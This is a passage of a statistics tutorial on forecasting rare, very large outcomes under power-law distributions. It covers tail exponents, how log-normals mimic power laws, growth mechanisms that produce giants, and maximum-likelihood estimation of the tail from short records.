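# Forecasting rare, very large outcomes when sizes follow a power law

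## What a heavy tail is and what it does to averages and records

For some quantities, a few cases can outweigh all the rest. Examples include deaths in wars, citations of scientific papers, audiences and the values of start-up companies. Three quarters of the interstate wars fought between 1823 and 2003 killed fewer than 26,625 soldiers in battle, while the Second World War killed more than 16.6 million, according to the data in Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). Forecasts of such quantities have to account for these rare, large cases because the total, the average and the record all depend on them. How often they occur depends on the upper end of the distribution, which statisticians call its tail.

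Most people's intuition comes from quantities without heavy tails, such as human height. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman notes that the tallest man on record measured 272 centimetres and the shortest 57, a ratio of 4.8. The ratio between the largest and smallest populations of American towns is at least 150,000. Heights follow the bell curve, in which values quickly become less likely as they get further from the average. About 2.3% of cases lie more than two standard deviations above the average, about three in 100,000 lie more than four above it, and fewer than one in a million billion lie more than eight above it.

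### The power law and its two exponents

A distribution has a heavy tail when its chance of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. An exponential loses the same fraction of its cases with every equal step up in size. A power law, the heavy tail that matters most here, loses the same fraction with every equal multiple:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−κ), for x ≥ x_min.

The left side is the chance that a case reaches size x or more. The exponent κ is the tail index, and a smaller κ means that very large cases are more frequent. The formula holds above the threshold x_min, since few real quantities follow it at all sizes. *Consumption and Wealth Tails in Heterogeneous-Agent Models* (2026) shows a distribution that is exponential up to a size of 900 and a power law with κ = 1.5 above that. Most of its cases are in the exponential part.

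Many papers work instead with the density, the relative frequency of cases close to size x:

p(x) = (κ / x_min) · (x / x_min)^(−α), with α = κ + 1.

Adding up the density over all sizes above x lowers the exponent by one, so the tail index κ equals the density exponent α minus 1. The two are easy to confuse because some papers use α for the tail index. Malevergne, Pisarenko and Sornette (2009) do this in *Gibrat's law for cities*, where they give α = 1.4 for the largest American cities. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, use α for the density exponent and give 2.4 for deaths in terrorist attacks. Both tails have κ = 1.4, so they are equally heavy.

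In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate a power law by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with roughly today's average of about 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (381 metres), while 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

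With a minimum height of 17 centimetres, an average ten times larger requires κ of about 1.11. In a population of 300 million, the counts for the record man, the giraffe and the skyscraper are then correct for people of those heights to the nearest centimetre. About 57,000 people would be *at least* as tall as the Empire State Building, and the tallest American would typically measure around 7,000 kilometres, more than the radius of the Earth. The figure of 180 million does not fit, because the same law puts about 18 million people within a centimetre of the minimum. Roughly 180 million people would be shorter than 39 centimetres.

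### Other heavy tails

Forecasters often meet two distributions whose tails are heavier than the bell curve's but lighter than a power law's. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The stretched exponential raises x to a power β below 1 inside an exponential, which slows its fall. *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* describes its tail as fatter than an exponential's and much thinner than a power law's, and reports a reasonable fit to all ten data sets it examines.

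The table gives the density of each distribution, leaving out constants. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) lists the forms used for the heavy-tailed ones. For the last column, all four distributions have the same median, and the top 1% of cases begins at the same size, about 16 times the median. Both values match a power law with κ = 1.4.

| Distribution | Density at x, without constants | Chance of exceeding ten times the top-1% size |
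|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²) | below 1 in 10^130 |
| Stretched exponential | x^(β−1) · exp(−λ x^β), β < 1 | 1 in 3.3 billion |
| Log-normal | (1/x) · exp(−(ln x − μ)² / 2σ²) | 1 in 90,000 |
| Power law | x^(−α) | 1 in 2,500 |

A record of a hundred cases would contain about one from the top 1%, so it would hardly help us tell the four apart at the upper end. Their forecasts for a case ten times larger differ by more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

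### When the average is infinite

The average of a distribution is the sum, over all sizes, of each size times its density. For a power law, each term is proportional to x · x^(−κ−1), or x^(−κ). The sum is finite only if κ is above 1, in which case the average is κ/(κ − 1) times the threshold. Otherwise the average is infinite. The variance, which measures spread, uses the square of the size, so the terms shrink more slowly, as x^(1−κ), and the sum is finite only if κ is above 2.

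The average is infinite when α < 2, which is κ < 1. Clauset and Woodard mistakenly give this as the condition for infinite variance. The difference matters for their data on deaths in terrorist attacks, where κ = 1.4 gives a finite average and an infinite variance.

Newman explains that when a power law has an infinite average, the average of any sample is still finite, but it varies enormously from sample to sample and is occasionally huge, so one sample's average is no guide to the next. Collecting more data does not fix this. Clauset estimates α = 1.53 for the battle deaths of wars above a threshold of 7,061 dead, which gives κ = 0.53. With that κ, a list of wars ten times as long would typically have an average about eight times as high.

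For κ between 1 and 2 the average exists, but sample averages approach it slowly. Halving the typical error of an average takes four times as many cases under a bell curve, and about eleven times as many at κ = 1.4. Clauset describes going down a line of Americans, in random order, whose heights follow a power law. There are long stretches of short people, then someone so tall that the running average jumps. Halfway through a long stretch, an observer could easily believe that people were getting shorter.

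### Four consequences at κ = 1.4

The value 1.4 is convenient because it describes both terrorist attacks (above a threshold of ten deaths) and large American cities.

A case that exceeds some size x has about a 4% chance (10^(−1.4)) of exceeding 10x, whatever the value of x. About 4% of attacks that kill at least 10 people kill at least 100, and about 4% of those kill at least 1,000. Newman shows that only power laws have this property, which is why physicists call them scale-free. It also lets a forecaster extrapolate from mid-sized cases to very large ones, provided the power law continues to hold at those sizes.

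*The average case beyond a threshold is 3.5 times the threshold.* This ratio is again κ/(κ − 1), and it is the same for every threshold. Under the model, attacks with at least 100 deaths average 350 deaths, and those with at least 1,000 average 3,500. By contrast, men taller than two metres average only a little above two metres. Half of the cases beyond a threshold stay below 1.64 times its value, but a minority of much larger ones pull the average up to 3.5 times. An event known only to have passed a threshold will therefore probably end not far beyond it, but planners should budget for a much larger one.

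*Ten times more cases make the largest about five times larger.* The largest of n cases should be near the size that one case in n exceeds. Setting (x / x_min)^(−κ) equal to 1/n gives x = x_min · n^(1/κ), so at κ = 1.4 ten times more cases multiply this size by 10^(1/1.4), or about 5.2. Every further tenfold increase multiplies it by the same factor, whereas the record of a bell-curve quantity rises only slowly as the sample grows. The largest case may also be far larger than the second largest. Clauset and Woodard note that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event. Under a power law, the largest case is at least r times the second largest with probability r^(−κ), whatever the number of cases, so at κ = 1.4 a sixfold gap should occur about 8% of the time.

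*One case can dominate a total.* A hundred cases with κ = 1.4 have an expected total of 350 thresholds, and the largest has an expected size of about 85, nearly a quarter of that. The largest case's share grows when the total is unusually large. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019), a survey for insurers, explains that the chance of a sum exceeding some very large value is nearly the chance that its largest term alone exceeds it. Physicists call this the principle of the single big jump (*The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, 2018). If those hundred cases added up to 1,000 thresholds, the most likely explanation would be one case of roughly 650 among 99 ordinary ones. By contrast, when a hundred people have an unusually high total height, many of them are somewhat tall.

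κ determines whether the largest case still dominates the total in a long record. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) cites a proof that the largest case's share of the total shrinks to zero as cases accumulate if and only if the average is finite. The share shrinks to zero slowly for κ = 1.4. It does not for war deaths, where κ = 0.53 and the total is on average only about twice the largest case, however many wars are added.

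Modest changes in κ make the same formulas give very different results. In the next table, the value for wars is Clauset's, and those for fortunes and citations are Newman's (α of 2.09 and 3.04). The value for stock indices is the "inverse cubic law", which *Estimating the tail index of Pareto-type distributions from geometric records* (2026) describes as well established for their swings.

| Quantity, above its threshold | κ | Chance of exceeding ten times a size already exceeded | Average beyond a threshold, in thresholds | Growth of the largest with ten times more cases |
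|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle deaths in interstate wars | 0.53 | 30% | infinite | 77-fold |
| Net worth of the richest Americans | 1.09 | 8% | 12 | 8-fold |
| Deaths in terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 4% | 3.5 | 5-fold |
| Citations of scientific papers | 2.04 | 0.9% | 2.0 | 3-fold |
| Swings of stock-market indices | 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 2-fold |

A small error in κ therefore matters little at the bottom of the table and a great deal at the top. κ also depends on how size is measured. Newman measures wars by battle deaths per 10,000 inhabitants of the countries involved and gets κ = 0.80, which still means an infinite average.

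### How a log-normal passes for a power law

All of this assumes that sizes follow a power law, and the usual evidence for that is a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. A power law appears on it as a straight line with slope −κ. A log-normal curves downwards, but the curve can be too slight to notice.

Malevergne and colleagues show why by rewriting the log-normal density as a power law whose exponent changes with x. The density is proportional to x^(−1−κ(x)), where κ(x) = (ln x − 2μ) / 2σ². The apparent tail index κ(x) rises without limit as x grows, so a log-normal's tail is eventually lighter than any power law's. If σ is large, the index rises very slowly. With σ = 3.4, it changes by only 0.3 while x grows a thousandfold. The slope on the graph changes by 0.6, which is still easy to miss among scattered points. With σ = 1.25, a value that another economist had estimated for American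 cities, the index changes by 1.5 over a hundredfold range, which a good test should detect, and theirs did. The thousand or so largest cities, home to more than half the population, fit a power law with κ of 1.4 ± 0.1, and the log-normal is the better model for the smaller ones.

It is sometimes unclear whether a tail is a power law or log-normal. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) examines power-outage data from five electricity utilities. A power-law tail is plausible for three of them and a log-normal tail for four, and the paper finds too little evidence in a direct comparison to prefer either. *How a "Hit" is Born* (2007) argues that researchers have very often mistaken log-normal popularity data for power laws. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) demonstrates the mistake with random draws from a log-normal with σ = 1, which is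 not even particularly heavy-tailed. Its graphs seem to show a clear power-law tail covering more than a fifth of the observations, but no value exceeds about 30, which is far too little spread for the power law that the graphs suggest.

The choice between a log-normal and a power law matters a great deal for extrapolation, though it may hardly matter for describing the data in hand, since both curves fit. In the comparison above, the two agreed on the top 1% but differed 36-fold on the frequency of cases ten times larger. For cases a hundred times larger, they differ more than 40,000-fold, with the power law giving 1 in 63,000 and the log-normal 1 in nearly three billion. The methods for estimating κ and testing the fit can narrow the choice, though seldom to one candidate.

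### From a distribution to a forecast

The tail of a distribution gives the chance that a single case is very large. Forecasting from it requires assumptions about how cases arise, usually that they are independent draws from the same distribution, so that the size of one carries no information about the size of the next. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch concede that this is an idealisation for terrorist attacks. Their database records the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events, one each for New York, Washington and Shanksville, which were clearly not independent.

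The other common assumption is that the process is stationary, meaning that the rate of events and the distribution of their sizes don't change over time. In the mid-twentieth century, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed a stationary model of war, in which wars break out at a constant average rate and their sizes follow a single power law. Clauset finds that a new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average from 1823 to 2003. Stationarity is hard to check when sizes are heavy-tailed, because even a stationary process produces long quiet spells that look like trends.

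A forecaster also needs a base rate, the share of a group that reaches the outcome, as a starting estimate before learning anything about individual members. Suppose sizes above some threshold follow a power law with tail exponent κ = 1.4, and a "giant" is any case at least a hundred times the threshold. The base rate for giants among cases above the threshold is then 100^(−1.4), or about 0.16%.

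If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one giant among the thousand cases is about 80%. The expected number of giants is 1.6, with about a 20% chance of none and an 8% chance of four or more. The count is fairly stable even though the sizes vary widely, because each case adds at most one to the count, however large it is.

The distribution doesn't help predict which cases will be the giants, because it assigns each of the thousand the same 0.16% chance. To do better, a forecaster needs some fact that separates the future giants from the rest, and needs it early enough to use.

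## How growth and chance produce a few giants

Most explanations of heavy tails rely on random growth, cumulative advantage, growth that stops at a random moment, or fixed differences in quality. Each of these can produce the same power law, for instance one with κ = 1.4, but they differ in whether a forecaster could pick out the future giants on the first day or only once they are already large.

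### Random growth and a floor

Suppose that a company's size changes each year by a random percentage, which does not depend on how large the company already is. The French economist Robert Gibrat described this process around 1930 and called it the law of proportionate effect. If F_t is the growth factor in year t, then

X_t = F_t · X_(t−1), so ln X_t = ln X_0 + ln F_1 + … + ln F_t.

A sum of many independent random terms tends towards a bell curve. The logarithm of a company's size is such a sum, so it approaches a bell curve, and size approaches a log-normal distribution. The variance of the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of years, so the largest companies pull further away from the typical one, even if all of them started at the same size.

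A small change turns the log-normal into a power law, as Mitzenmacher (2001) shows in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions*. His example is a simple case of a model of incomes that the economist David Champernowne published in 1953. In each period a person's income doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3. The average income stays the same, but the typical income falls about a thousandfold over thirty periods. Now add a floor m, so that anyone at the floor who would have halved stays there instead. Incomes settle into a steady distribution, in which as many people move up from each level as move down to it from the level above. If p_k is the share of people with income 2^k · m, this means

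p_k · 1/3 = p_(k+1) · 2/3, so p_(k+1) = p_k / 2.

Each time the income level doubles, the number of people who earn at least that much halves. The chance of an income of at least x is therefore m/x, where m is the minimum income, which is a power law with κ = 1.

The argument also works for other growth factors. Suppose the tail has settled into the form C · x^(−κ). After one more period, the chance of exceeding x is the average of C · (x/F)^(−κ) over the possible factors F, which equals C · x^(−κ) · E[F^κ], where E stands for the average. The tail keeps its form only if

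E[F^κ] = 1.

Champernowne's doubling and halving satisfies this condition at κ = 1. If the chance of doubling drops from 33% to 27.5%, κ rises to 1.4. Harry Kesten proved a general result of this kind in 1973. It covers processes with a floor and also those with a constant inflow, such as a steady number of migrants arriving in every city whatever its size. The inflow keeps small cities from vanishing but hardly affects large ones, so κ stays the same.

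In this process, nobody can identify the future giants at the start, because everyone faces the same odds in every period. Past growth doesn't help either, since two people with equal incomes have equal prospects even if one has been rising for years and the other falling. Current income does help, but only late. In the example with κ = 1, a person's chance of reaching a high income before dropping back to the floor is roughly their current income divided by the target. If the target is 1,024 times the floor, someone at 32 times the floor has about a 3% chance, and the chance reaches 50% only at 512 times the floor.

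### Cumulative advantage and the first-mover effect

Under cumulative advantage, new members keep arriving and existing ones grow in proportion to their size. The statistician Udny Yule used the idea in 1925 to explain why a few genera of plants contain so many species. Herbert Simon generalised it in 1955 to words, cities and incomes, and Derek de Solla Price later applied it to citations.

Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, solves a version of Price's model. Papers appear one after another, and each cites m earlier papers on average. The probability that an earlier paper is cited is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations it already has and r is a positive constant that gives uncited papers a chance of a first citation.

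When n papers have appeared, they have about mn citations between them, so the values of k + r add up to n(m + r). The next paper therefore adds on average m(k + r) / (n(m + r)) citations to a paper that has k. This means that each 1% growth of the field raises k + r by m/(m + r) of 1%. The i-th paper starts with no citations when n = i, so on average

k + r = r · (n/i)^(1/κ), with κ = 1 + r/m.

A paper on this path has more than k citations if its position in order of publication, i/n, is below (1 + k/r)^(−κ). The fraction of papers with more than k citations is therefore also (1 + k/r)^(−κ), which for large k is a power law with tail index κ. Newman's exact solution has a density exponent of 2 + r/m, and since the density exponent is one more than the tail index, this gives the same κ.

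This derivation uses only one fact about a paper, the order in which it entered the field. With m = 10 and r = 4, κ is 1.4. In a field of 10,000 papers, the expected number of citations is about 550 for the 10th paper, about 100 for the 100th, 17 for the 1,000th and fewer than 3 for the 5,000th. This first-mover effect is permanent, because a paper that enters ten times earlier keeps a value of k + r about five times as high on average, however large the field becomes. About 1% of all papers reach 100 citations, but the 1,000th paper has less than a one-in-a-million chance of doing so. *A phase transition for preferential attachment models with additive fitness* (2020) describes the "rich-get-richer" effect as an old-get-richer effect.

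Papers that enter together still end up with different citation counts because of luck. In this example, early papers typically deviate from their average path by about half the average. Most of that luck comes in the first few citations, which later growth multiplies. If the forecaster knows how large the field will become, the remaining relative uncertainty about the final count of a paper with j citations is at most about 1/√(j + r), which is about 10% at 96 citations. Under pure cumulative advantage, a forecaster can therefore use entry dates to narrow the list of candidates on the first day, and can nearly settle it after a short wait.

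This explanation does not fit the web. In *Comment to 'Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks'*, Adamic and Huberman (2000) counted the links to 260,000 sites and found a power law with a density exponent of 1.94, or κ of 0.94. Among 120,000 sites, they found a correlation of only 0.03 between a site's age and its number of links. They attribute this to sites growing in proportion to their size, but each at its own rate.

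Bornholdt and Ebel, in *World-Wide Web scaling exponent from Simon's 1955 model*, instead use Simon's version, which fixes only the combined growth of all items of a given size. Some of those items may grow much faster than others, so age need not predict size. They estimate a density exponent of 2.1 for web links (κ = 1.1). A power-law tail is therefore compatible with a strong first-mover effect or with none. Newman's tests on citations found a strong effect in some fields and none in another.

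The power law also requires growth to be proportional to size, or close to it. According to *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth* (Golosovsky, 2018), a network tends towards winner-takes-all if growth rises faster than size, and its tail becomes a stretched exponential if growth rises more slowly. Growth rises as roughly the 1.25th power of size in large data sets on citations of papers and patents, and as a power of 0.8 to 0.9 in networks of film actors and scientific collaborators. Growth slightly faster than proportional can still produce a power law over a very wide range, so the data may look straight on a log-log graph long before one winner takes over.

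### Growth that stops at a random time

A power law can also arise with no advantage to size and no variation in growth. Suppose that every member of a group starts at size x_0 and grows at the same constant rate g until something ends its growth, which happens at a constant rate s. The chance of still growing after t years is e^(−st), and reaching size x takes ln(x/x_0) / g years. Hence

P(X ≥ x) = e^(−s · ln(x/x_0) / g) = (x/x_0)^(−s/g), so κ = s/g.

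The tail index is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) treats this as one case of a general way to get a power law by combining two exponential relationships. This explanation is appealing because exponentials are common in nature, whereas a power law seems to require special conditions.

If members grow 10% a year and stop growing at a rate of 14% a year, κ is 1.4. Growing a hundredfold takes 46 years, and 0.16% of members last that long. Nothing distinguishes them beforehand. After ten years, a quarter of the group is still growing. Each of these members is 2.7 times its original size and has a 0.64% chance of reaching 100 times that original size. After thirty years, 1.5% are still growing, and each has about an 11% chance. The forecast has improved only because the others have dropped out. A forecaster who understood why growth stops,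 and could see which members were about to run out of money or room, might do better, but a record of sizes doesn't include that information.

The same formula applies to a population in which no member stops growing. Suppose that members enter at a rate that rises by 14% a year, that each then grows at 10% a year, and that a researcher measures all of them on one day. The share of members older than t years is e^(−0.14t), so κ is again 1.4. The largest member is the oldest, so anyone with a list of entry dates could have identified it from the start. The list of sizes would look like one from a population whose members do stop, but in that population the giants can't be identified until late.

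Variation in growth makes the tail heavier. Mitzenmacher describes a result by the statistician William Reed, in which members grow randomly, as in Gibrat's process, and stop at random times. The sizes of members of any one age follow a log-normal, but sizes across all ages follow a power law at each end and something close to a log-normal in the middle. If the logarithm of size drifts upwards by g a year with variance v, κ is the positive solution of gκ + vκ²/2 = s. In the example above, yearly swings of about 30% (v = 0.09) lower κ from 1.4 to 0.97, which makes the average infinite.

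### Differences in quality

The giants may also have been better from the start. In *Scale-free Networks without Growth or Preferential Attachment*, Caldarelli, Capocci and colleagues build networks that don't grow and whose members don't attract links by already having many. Each member has a fixed "fitness", a number representing its importance or appeal. If fitness follows a power law, so does the number of links per member. More surprisingly, a power law also appears when fitness follows an exponential distribution and two members link whenever their fitnesses add up to more than a threshold z.

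The power law arises as it does with random stopping, with fitness in place of time. A member with fitness x links to everyone whose fitness exceeds z − x, which is a share e^(−(z−x)) of the group, so its number of links is proportional to e^x. Because fitness is exponentially distributed and links grow exponentially with fitness, the number of links follows a power law with κ = 1 (a density exponent of 2).

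A forecaster who could measure fitness could identify future giants on the first day. This is seldom possible, because the usual way to estimate the fitness of a new paper or web page is to see how fast it attracts attention, which takes time.

Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009), in *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, estimated quality in this way from monthly crawls between June 2006 and June 2007. Only 6.5% of the pages that lasted the year gained more than a couple of links. Growth rates among these pages followed an exponential distribution, which cumulative advantage amplified into a power law with κ = 1 (a density exponent of 2), even among pages of the same age. Of the pages that passed 1,000 links that year, 48% were not among those with the most links at the start. Had existing links alone decided the outcome, none of that 48% would have passed. Kong and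 colleagues call these pages "talented", but they measured talent by growth, so the figure also includes any luck that lasted through the year.

When both quality and cumulative advantage drive growth, the eventual giant may not exist yet. *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) analyses a network in which new links go to members in proportion to both their size and their fitness. Under some distributions of fitness, fitter members grow faster and their sizes have a heavier-tailed distribution. Under others, a constant share of all links keeps moving to ever fitter members, so a list of present members may not include the future leader.

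### Why the tail does not reveal the process

A close match between a predicted and an observed κ is weak evidence that the modeled process produced the data. Yule's model, with about three species per genus, gives κ = 1.5 for flowering plants, and the data that he and the botanist John Willis had collected gave 1.5 ± 0.1. But species never die out in the model, so it cannot be a realistic account of how genera reached their sizes.

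The shape of the tail is not enough to identify the process that produced it. *How a "Hit" is Born* connects log-normal popularity with people who choose independently, and power-law popularity with people who influence one another. But Caldarelli and colleagues obtain a power law without any influence, and Gibrat's process gives a log-normal whether or not people copy each other. A minimum size, or a mixture of young and old members, is enough to turn a log-normal into a power law. Mitzenmacher doubts that a definitive answer is possible for some data, since slightly different assumptions may hold in seemingly similar situations.

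Some routes to a power law involve neither growth nor quality. In the 1950s Benoit Mandelbrot derived one for word frequencies by working out which frequencies convey the most information for a given transmission effort. He and Simon argued about their rival explanations in a journal for years. Addition can also produce power-law tails. When a total combines many independent quantities with infinite variance, the only shapes its distribution can settle into have such tails, so a straight line on a log-log graph may reflect only the adding together of several heavy-tailed sources.

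Golosovsky shows that watching growth as it happens also cannot identify cumulative advantage, because popular items can gain more without it. Among papers of the same age whose quality differs but stays fixed, those with more citations are on average better, so they also gain more the next year. If quality varies widely, expected growth is proportional to k + 1, where k is the number of citations a paper already has. This is Price's rule with r = 1. He confirmed the result by simulating 400,000 papers with log-normal quality and no effect of popularity.

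Comparing items of the same age is more informative. Under basic cumulative advantage, they grow along similar paths and their sizes have a narrow, nearly exponential spread. Golosovsky cites measurements on Wikipedia and citation networks in which the spread is much wider, which suggests that items differ in quality or at least in growth rate. *Predicted and Verified Deviations from Zipf's law in Ecology of Competing Products* (2011) recommends measuring entry, exit and proportional growth directly and then checking whether they give the observed exponent. This is a stricter test than fitting the exponent first and explaining it afterwards, because the inputs are measured separately from the exponent.

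Repeated outcomes can separate lasting differences from passing luck, as rerunning the same market does more directly in the experiment with songs by Matthew Salganik and colleagues. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of programmers' projects by how many other software packages came to depend on them. They then correlated the impacts of projects k places apart in the same career and fitted

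r(k) = A + B · ρ^k, with ρ below 1.

Lasting differences between people, represented by A, keep even a person's projects far apart in time correlated. Momentum from an earlier success, represented by the second term, fades. In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis, lasting differences accounted for about a fifth of the persistence and momentum for the rest. They warn that the lasting part may reflect visibility or position as well as skill. A programmer's biggest success was almost equally likely to be any of their projects, though slightly more likely to be an early one. A track record therefore helps a forecaster judge whose next project has better odds, especially soon after a success, but is little help in predicting which project will be that person's biggest.

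## Estimating the tail from a short record

Whatever process produced a set of sizes, a forecaster can estimate the tail index κ from the sizes themselves. Only the cases above the threshold help, and there are often few of them. Suppose that the sizes recorded above a threshold of 10 are these invented values:

11, 12, 14, 17, 21, 28, 40, 65, 130 and 480.

The forecaster wants to know the chance that the next case above 10 will exceed 1,000, about twice the largest so far.

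### Why a fitted line misleads

A power law appears as a straight line with slope −κ on logarithmic scales, so one way to estimate κ is to plot the share of cases at least as large as each size and fit a line to the points. For the ten values, least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives κ = 0.61 with a standard error (the typical size of an estimate's error) of 0.01. The line accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the points and implies a 6% chance of exceeding 1,000. Maximum likelihood, the better method explained below, gives κ = 0.79 with a standard error of 0.25, and a 2.6% chance of exceeding 1,000.

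The points look orderly because they are not independent. Every case above 65 is also a case above 40, so neighbouring points lie near a smooth curve even when its slope is far from the true one. The usual standard error formula assumes independent points, which is why it gives 0.01. The few largest values also have the most influence on the fitted line, although chance affects them most.

Fitting a line to a histogram on logarithmic axes can badly underestimate the tail exponent κ. Most bins in the far tail are empty, and since zero has no logarithm, they drop out of the fit and the tail looks thicker than it is. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a power law with κ = 1.5, and a line through the histogram gave κ = 0.39 ± 0.05. A line through the ranked values gave 1.487, but its standard error of 0.0003 was far too small. Maximum likelihood gave 1.50 ± 0.02.

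Judging the fit by eye is no safer. Clauset and colleagues also drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three samples looked roughly straight on the graph. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* had already warned that such graphical fits can be "grossly erroneous".

### The standard procedure

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman combined several existing methods into a procedure that *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) calls canonical. The procedure applies to a collection of sizes and needs adapting for a price that rises as a power of time, which is a different kind of power law.

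The forecaster first chooses the threshold x_min. For each candidate, they discard the smaller cases, fit a power law to the rest and measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap at any size between the fitted and actual shares of cases below that size. They then choose the threshold with the smallest distance. The distance is larger when the threshold is too low, because some of the remaining cases don't follow a power law, and when it is too high, because few cases remain and chance has more effect.

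The second step is to estimate κ by maximum likelihood, which means finding the value of κ that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n cases above the threshold, the logarithm of their joint probability density is

ln L = n ln κ − n ln x_min − (κ + 1) · Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

As κ changes, this rises or falls at a rate of n/κ − Σ ln(x_i / x_min). The rate is zero at the maximum, so

κ = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

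The estimate of κ is one divided by the average logarithm of x/x_min, because these logarithms follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/κ. Statisticians call it the Hill estimator, after Bruce Hill, who proposed it in 1975.

The standard error is about κ/√n, which follows from how sharply ln L curves at its peak. In small samples the estimate is also slightly too high, on average by a factor of n/(n − 1). Clauset and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 50 cases for a reliable estimate of κ. In a test where the distribution departed only gently from a power law below the threshold, they found that locating the threshold well took about 1,000 cases above it.

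For whole-number data, such as counts of deaths or citations, the formula needs x_min − ½ in place of x_min. The corrected formula is accurate to about 1% if x_min is at least 6. Without the correction, the formula gave κ = 3.46 for such data with a true κ of 1.5 and an x_min of 1.

A power law can be fitted to any set of numbers, so the third step is to test whether the fit is good enough. The forecaster generates a few thousand artificial records as long as the real one. Each artificial case is drawn either from the fitted power law or at random from the real cases below the threshold, with probabilities that match the shares of real cases above and below it. The forecaster then estimates a new threshold and power law for each artificial record and measures the record's distance from that fit. Refitting keeps the comparison fair, because the real record's distance was also measured from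 a curve fitted to it.

The p-value is the share of artificial records that lie further from their fitted curves than the real record lies from its fitted curve. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A high p-value means only that the test detected no conflict with a power law, which is weak evidence for one if the record is short.

The last step compares the power law with rival tails, such as the log-normal. For each case, the forecaster takes the logarithm of its density under the power law, subtracts the logarithm of its density under the rival, and adds up the differences:

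R = Σ [ln p₁(x_i) − ln p₂(x_i)].

A positive R means that the power law fits better. R is a sum of n varying terms, so its random error is about √n times their standard deviation. If the absolute value of R is less than about 1.6 times that error, its sign could easily be due to chance, and the comparison is inconclusive.

### The ten values

Dividing each of the ten sizes by 10 and taking the natural logarithm gives 0.095, 0.182, 0.336, 0.531, 0.742, 1.030, 1.386, 1.872, 2.565 and 3.871. They add up to 12.61, so κ = 10/12.61 = 0.79, and the standard error is 0.79/√10 = 0.25. The chance that a case above 10 exceeds 1,000 is 100^(−0.79), or about 2.6%.

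| How the forecaster treats the ten values | κ | Chance that a case above 10 exceeds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.79 | 2.6% |
| One standard error lower | 0.54 | 8.2% |
| One standard error higher | 1.04 | 0.8% |
| Maximum likelihood without the 480 | 1.03 | 0.9% |
| Least-squares line | 0.61 | 6% |

The largest of the ten cases accounts for 31% of the sum of logarithms. Leaving it out cuts the forecast to a third of its value and moves κ from below 1 to above 1, which turns an infinite average into a finite one. A forecaster who deletes the largest case as an outlier therefore makes a large, hidden change to the forecast.

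The range in the table covers only one standard error. The sum of the logarithms follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.38 to 1.35 for κ and a corresponding range of 0.2% to 17% for the chance. Both ranges still depend on the power law being correct and on 10 being the right threshold.

The simulation test would not reject the power law. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.073, and the smallest possible distance for ten cases is 0.05. Nearly every real sample of ten from a power law would fit less well, which shows that the values are invented.

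### What choosing the threshold costs

The formula κ/√n assumes that the threshold is known. Forecasters usually pick the threshold using the same data, which makes the estimate less certain than the formula implies. Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018), in *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, measured the effect on simulated records that follow a power law throughout, where the best choice is to keep every case. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method kept fewer than three quarters of the cases in about a quarter of these records, and fewer than half in 8%. The variance of the κ estimate was 88% higher than with every case kept, and the usual 95% interval missed the true κ more than 8% of the time.

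Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data* that the PLFit estimate of κ approaches the true value as the record grows, even if the tail only gradually becomes a power law. Their proof covers continuous measurements but not whole-number data.

When sizes are whole numbers, many cases can be tied exactly at the threshold. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, studied a version of the method that may keep only some of the tied cases, using 3,440 sets of link counts from real networks. In 9.9% of them, the number of tied cases included in the fit determined whether κ was above or below 2, and so whether the variance looked finite. The range of thresholds searched can matter even more. For a network of 9,875 physicists linked by joint papers, an unrestricted search kept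 the 58 best-connected and gave κ = 6.05, while a search that had to keep between 162 and 646 chose 579 and gave 3.02.

The uncertainty carries over to forecasts. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) simulated records of 1,000 cases and computed 90% intervals for the chance of at least one catastrophic event, using the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random resamples of the data. The intervals contained the true chance about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. One failure came from fixing the threshold in advance, and the other from estimating it when the tail was only approximately a power law. In the latter case, the method tended to set both the threshold and κ too low, which made the tail look too heavy.

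### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory provides a way to estimate a tail without first assuming a power law. It rests on a theorem about the largest of n independent cases. For a power law, the chance that all n cases stay below x is

[1 − (x/x_min)^(−κ)]^n ≈ exp(−n · (x/x_min)^(−κ)).

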